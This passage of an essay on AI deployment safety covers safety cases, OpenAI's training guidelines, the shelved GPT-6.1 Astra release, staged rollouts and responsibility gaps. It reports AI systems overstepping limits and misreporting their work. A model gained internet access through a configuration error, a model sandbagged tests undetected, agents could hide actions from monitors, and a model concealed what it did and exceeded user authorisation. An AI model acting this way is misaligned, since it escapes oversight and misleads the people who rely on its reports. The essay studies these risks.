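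An argument like this can form part of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. The hospital's safety case would break the claim that its agent is safe enough into smaller claims, such as that the agent can't reach the internet and that the clerk notices bad changes, and give evidence for each.

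The developer still has to forecast whether the barriers will hold. If an escape would do 10 million units of harm, its probability must be below 1 in 20 million per use, or the expected harm will cancel the remaining benefit of 0.5 units. Engineers usually know more about a firewall than about a learned policy, but a capable agent may look for ways through the firewall, and then whether the firewall holds depends on the agent too.

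OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that new complexity at each level of capability makes them hard to construct as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

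The guidelines call for evidence of how training discourages bad behaviour, how well the environment contains the model, and how reliably monitors detect problems. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests, keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and attack their own sandboxes to find gaps. A sandbox is a closed environment in which a model can act without affecting anything outside.

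According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also require someone outside the team that wrote the safety case to look for flaws in it and write a dissent, to which the team must reply. Any of the senior reviewers can then veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run stops automatically. This last rule suits an unpredictable system because it doesn't require a forecast of what the model would do next.

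Thezvi called the guidelines a good list but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about reasoning from a list of known risks. That concern seems right, because a risk nobody thought of is the most likely to lack a safeguard. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misconduct as an incident even when a barrier stops it. This would give developers much more evidence, since attempts are more common than successes.

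OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models that September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A safety case that relied on the monitoring before the patches would have had a false premise, even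 if the rest of it was sound.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that by 1 December OpenAI's leaders were proposing a similar requirement for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal left open who would enforce this. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures for its own models.

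### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day OpenAI published its guidelines, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI based the decision on internal tests of the finished model, not on the guidelines, which cover training but not release.

The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had passed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites, as part of the evidence for releasing it, a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, though that rate may still be unacceptable. The overview also reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught.

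Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had done, and more prone to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it was better in other ways, including writing and handling complex jobs. OpenAI began studying what had caused the problems and hoped to train later models from the same base.

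OpenAI could make this decision without forecasting how much harm the model would do, because it had a standard and the model fell below it. The deception was a particularly good reason to stop, because a model that misreports its own actions also damages the evidence for any later judgement about it. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, since customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as normal business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but very profitable.

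### Releases that can be undone

A developer can also release a model to a few people first and withdraw it if it fails. This flexibility is valuable when the developer expects to learn something from the limited release.

Suppose again that each use does 1 unit of good and each failure does 10,000 units of harm. The developer thinks it equally likely that the model never fails and that it fails once in 1,000 uses. If it fails at that rate, each use does 9 units more harm than good on average. The developer can release the model for a million uses at once, or try it for 5,000 uses and continue only if it notices no failure.

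| Plan | Expected total value |
|---|---|
| Don't release | 0 |
| Release for a million uses at once | -4,000,000 |
| Trial first, noticing every failure | about +447,000 |
| Trial first, noticing one failure in ten | about -2,240,000 |

The trial costs 20,000 on average but makes the release worthwhile, because a bad model has a 99 per cent chance of failing at least once in the trial's 5,000 uses. If the developer notices only one failure in ten, a bad model has a 61 per cent chance of passing, and the trial no longer makes the release worthwhile. A model that hides its failures therefore undermines gradual release as well as safety cases.

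According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations and planned to release it to paying customers within days, but gave only a small group of trusted testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities. A few days is enough to notice common failures, but probably not rare ones.

Some releases can't be undone. In 2025, Altman delayed a model that anyone would have been able to download, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports. Even when a company keeps the weights, withdrawing a model doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as publishing a patient's records.

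David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, criticises the company's practice of releasing models and learning from what happens. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that fixing problems only after they emerge effectively guarantees failures, and that an irreversible loss of control would be worse than any nuclear meltdown. He also cites an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. His argument is strongest for harms that nobody can reverse, while trial and error is a good way to learn from mistakes that can be corrected, such as an error in an appointment list.

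### Rules for the developer

Fixed rules require even less forecasting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model that reaches "High" dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. To apply these rules, the company has to know what the model *can* do, which is often easier to find out than what it will do.

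A developer may have reason to hold back a model without knowing that it is dangerous. Because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, it expanded its safety testing of the model in August 2026 and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company also held back a large training run until 28 August, when new requirements were in place. OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason not to go ahead, whereas a liberal rule for choosing with a range of probabilities would have permitted either choice.

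A developer also has Ulysses' reason for adopting rules in advance, because it can predict that its own judgement of the risk may become too favourable when a valuable model is ready and a competitor is close behind. But OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations of the group that oversees the framework, and they have to judge what counts as "sufficiently" minimised. The framework therefore offers limited protection against their own poor judgement, as the ropes would have if Ulysses had been able to untie himself. When Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development, he argued that OpenAI and the other defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

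### Should an AI system follow rules or its own forecasts?

An AI agent in the middle of a long task may face a choice like Stella's. Suppose it could finish a repair by using a password without permission, and it expects to put everything back afterwards. Its justification for using the password depends on what it does later, and the experiments on self-prediction give little reason to trust a model's forecast of its own behaviour.

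Even an accurate agent can be wrong in most of the exceptions it makes to a rule. Suppose that breaking the rule is best in 100 tasks out of a million, and that the agent recognises all of them. If it also wrongly breaks the rule in one of every 1,000 other tasks, it will make about 1,000 unjustified exceptions. Only about 9 per cent of its exceptions will be justified, although its judgement is correct in 99.9 per cent of tasks.

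In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and a model may generalise badly from rules it doesn't understand. It still asks Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour, and to treat a conclusion that conflicts seriously with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. It also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude must keep to these even if it predicts that doing so will lead Anthropic to retrain it to break one later. An actualist who cared only about minimising violations would tell Claude to break a limit now if that meant fewer violations overall, just as they would tell the murderer to kill one person today to avoid killing ten tomorrow.

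The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on authority. It ranks instructions by who gives them and tells the model not to pursue goals beyond those the instructions imply. On longer tasks, the model should stay within a scope it has agreed with the user. Both companies revise these documents as their models change.

A consequentialist can ask why an agent should keep a rule when it can see that breaking it would be better. For example, an agent that stops to ask permission while a patient's data is leaking does harm by obeying. Anthropic acknowledges in its document that its absolute limits may occasionally be wrong. The best consequentialist defence of rules is that often neither the agent nor its supervisors can reliably tell when breaking one would be better. An outsider can check whether an agent used a forbidden password, but can't easily check whether its forecast was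 honest. This defence weakens as agents' forecasts improve and people find ways to verify them.

Caution can also make an agent less useful in ordinary work. Jain described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and persisting when a task gets hard, and an agent that asks about every step hardly acts on its own. Writing a rule down also doesn't ensure that training will produce a policy that follows it. The Model Spec already required OpenAI's models to stay in scope, but GPT-6.1 Astra didn't do so reliably.

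### Who is responsible?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He thought we can hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can meet this condition. But a learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does. Matthias concluded that we can't fairly blame anyone for a growing class of machine actions. He thought society would have to face this gap because it wasn't realistic to stop using such machines.

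One way to fill the gap would be to hold the machine responsible. Kasirzadeh and McGeer take this possibility seriously for systems trained by reinforcement learning, because such systems acquire abilities through practice and feedback, somewhat as people and animals do. But even if a system could be responsible in some sense, that would do little for the people it harmed, since it has no money to compensate them.

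The more common reply is that deploying an unpredictable system is itself a choice. Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that, as a precaution, we may call a dog aggressive if there is any real chance it will attack. An owner who knows this and lets the dog loose in a playground can't excuse himself by saying that he couldn't predict which child it would bite. Similarly, a developer may be unable to foresee a particular harmful act but still know that its model sometimes exceeds its authority. In his request for a court order, Florida's attorney general accuses the defendants of such ignorance, saying that they "provide a service without fully knowing how it works".

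Developers can also decide in advance who is accountable for a system. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a training run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. Assigning responsibility beforehand is easier than working out after an incident which of several hundred engineers should have foreseen it.

The reply works less well when a developer has tested carefully, limited the release and disclosed the remaining risk, but still causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to suspect. The developer chose to take a risk, but perhaps a reasonable one, and it would be unfair to blame it as if it had been reckless. The law can still make it pay for the harm, as it sometimes does with careful owners of dangerous animals. Nobody needs to have predicted the act for this kind of compensation to work, but the damage must be small enough for somebody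 to pay for.
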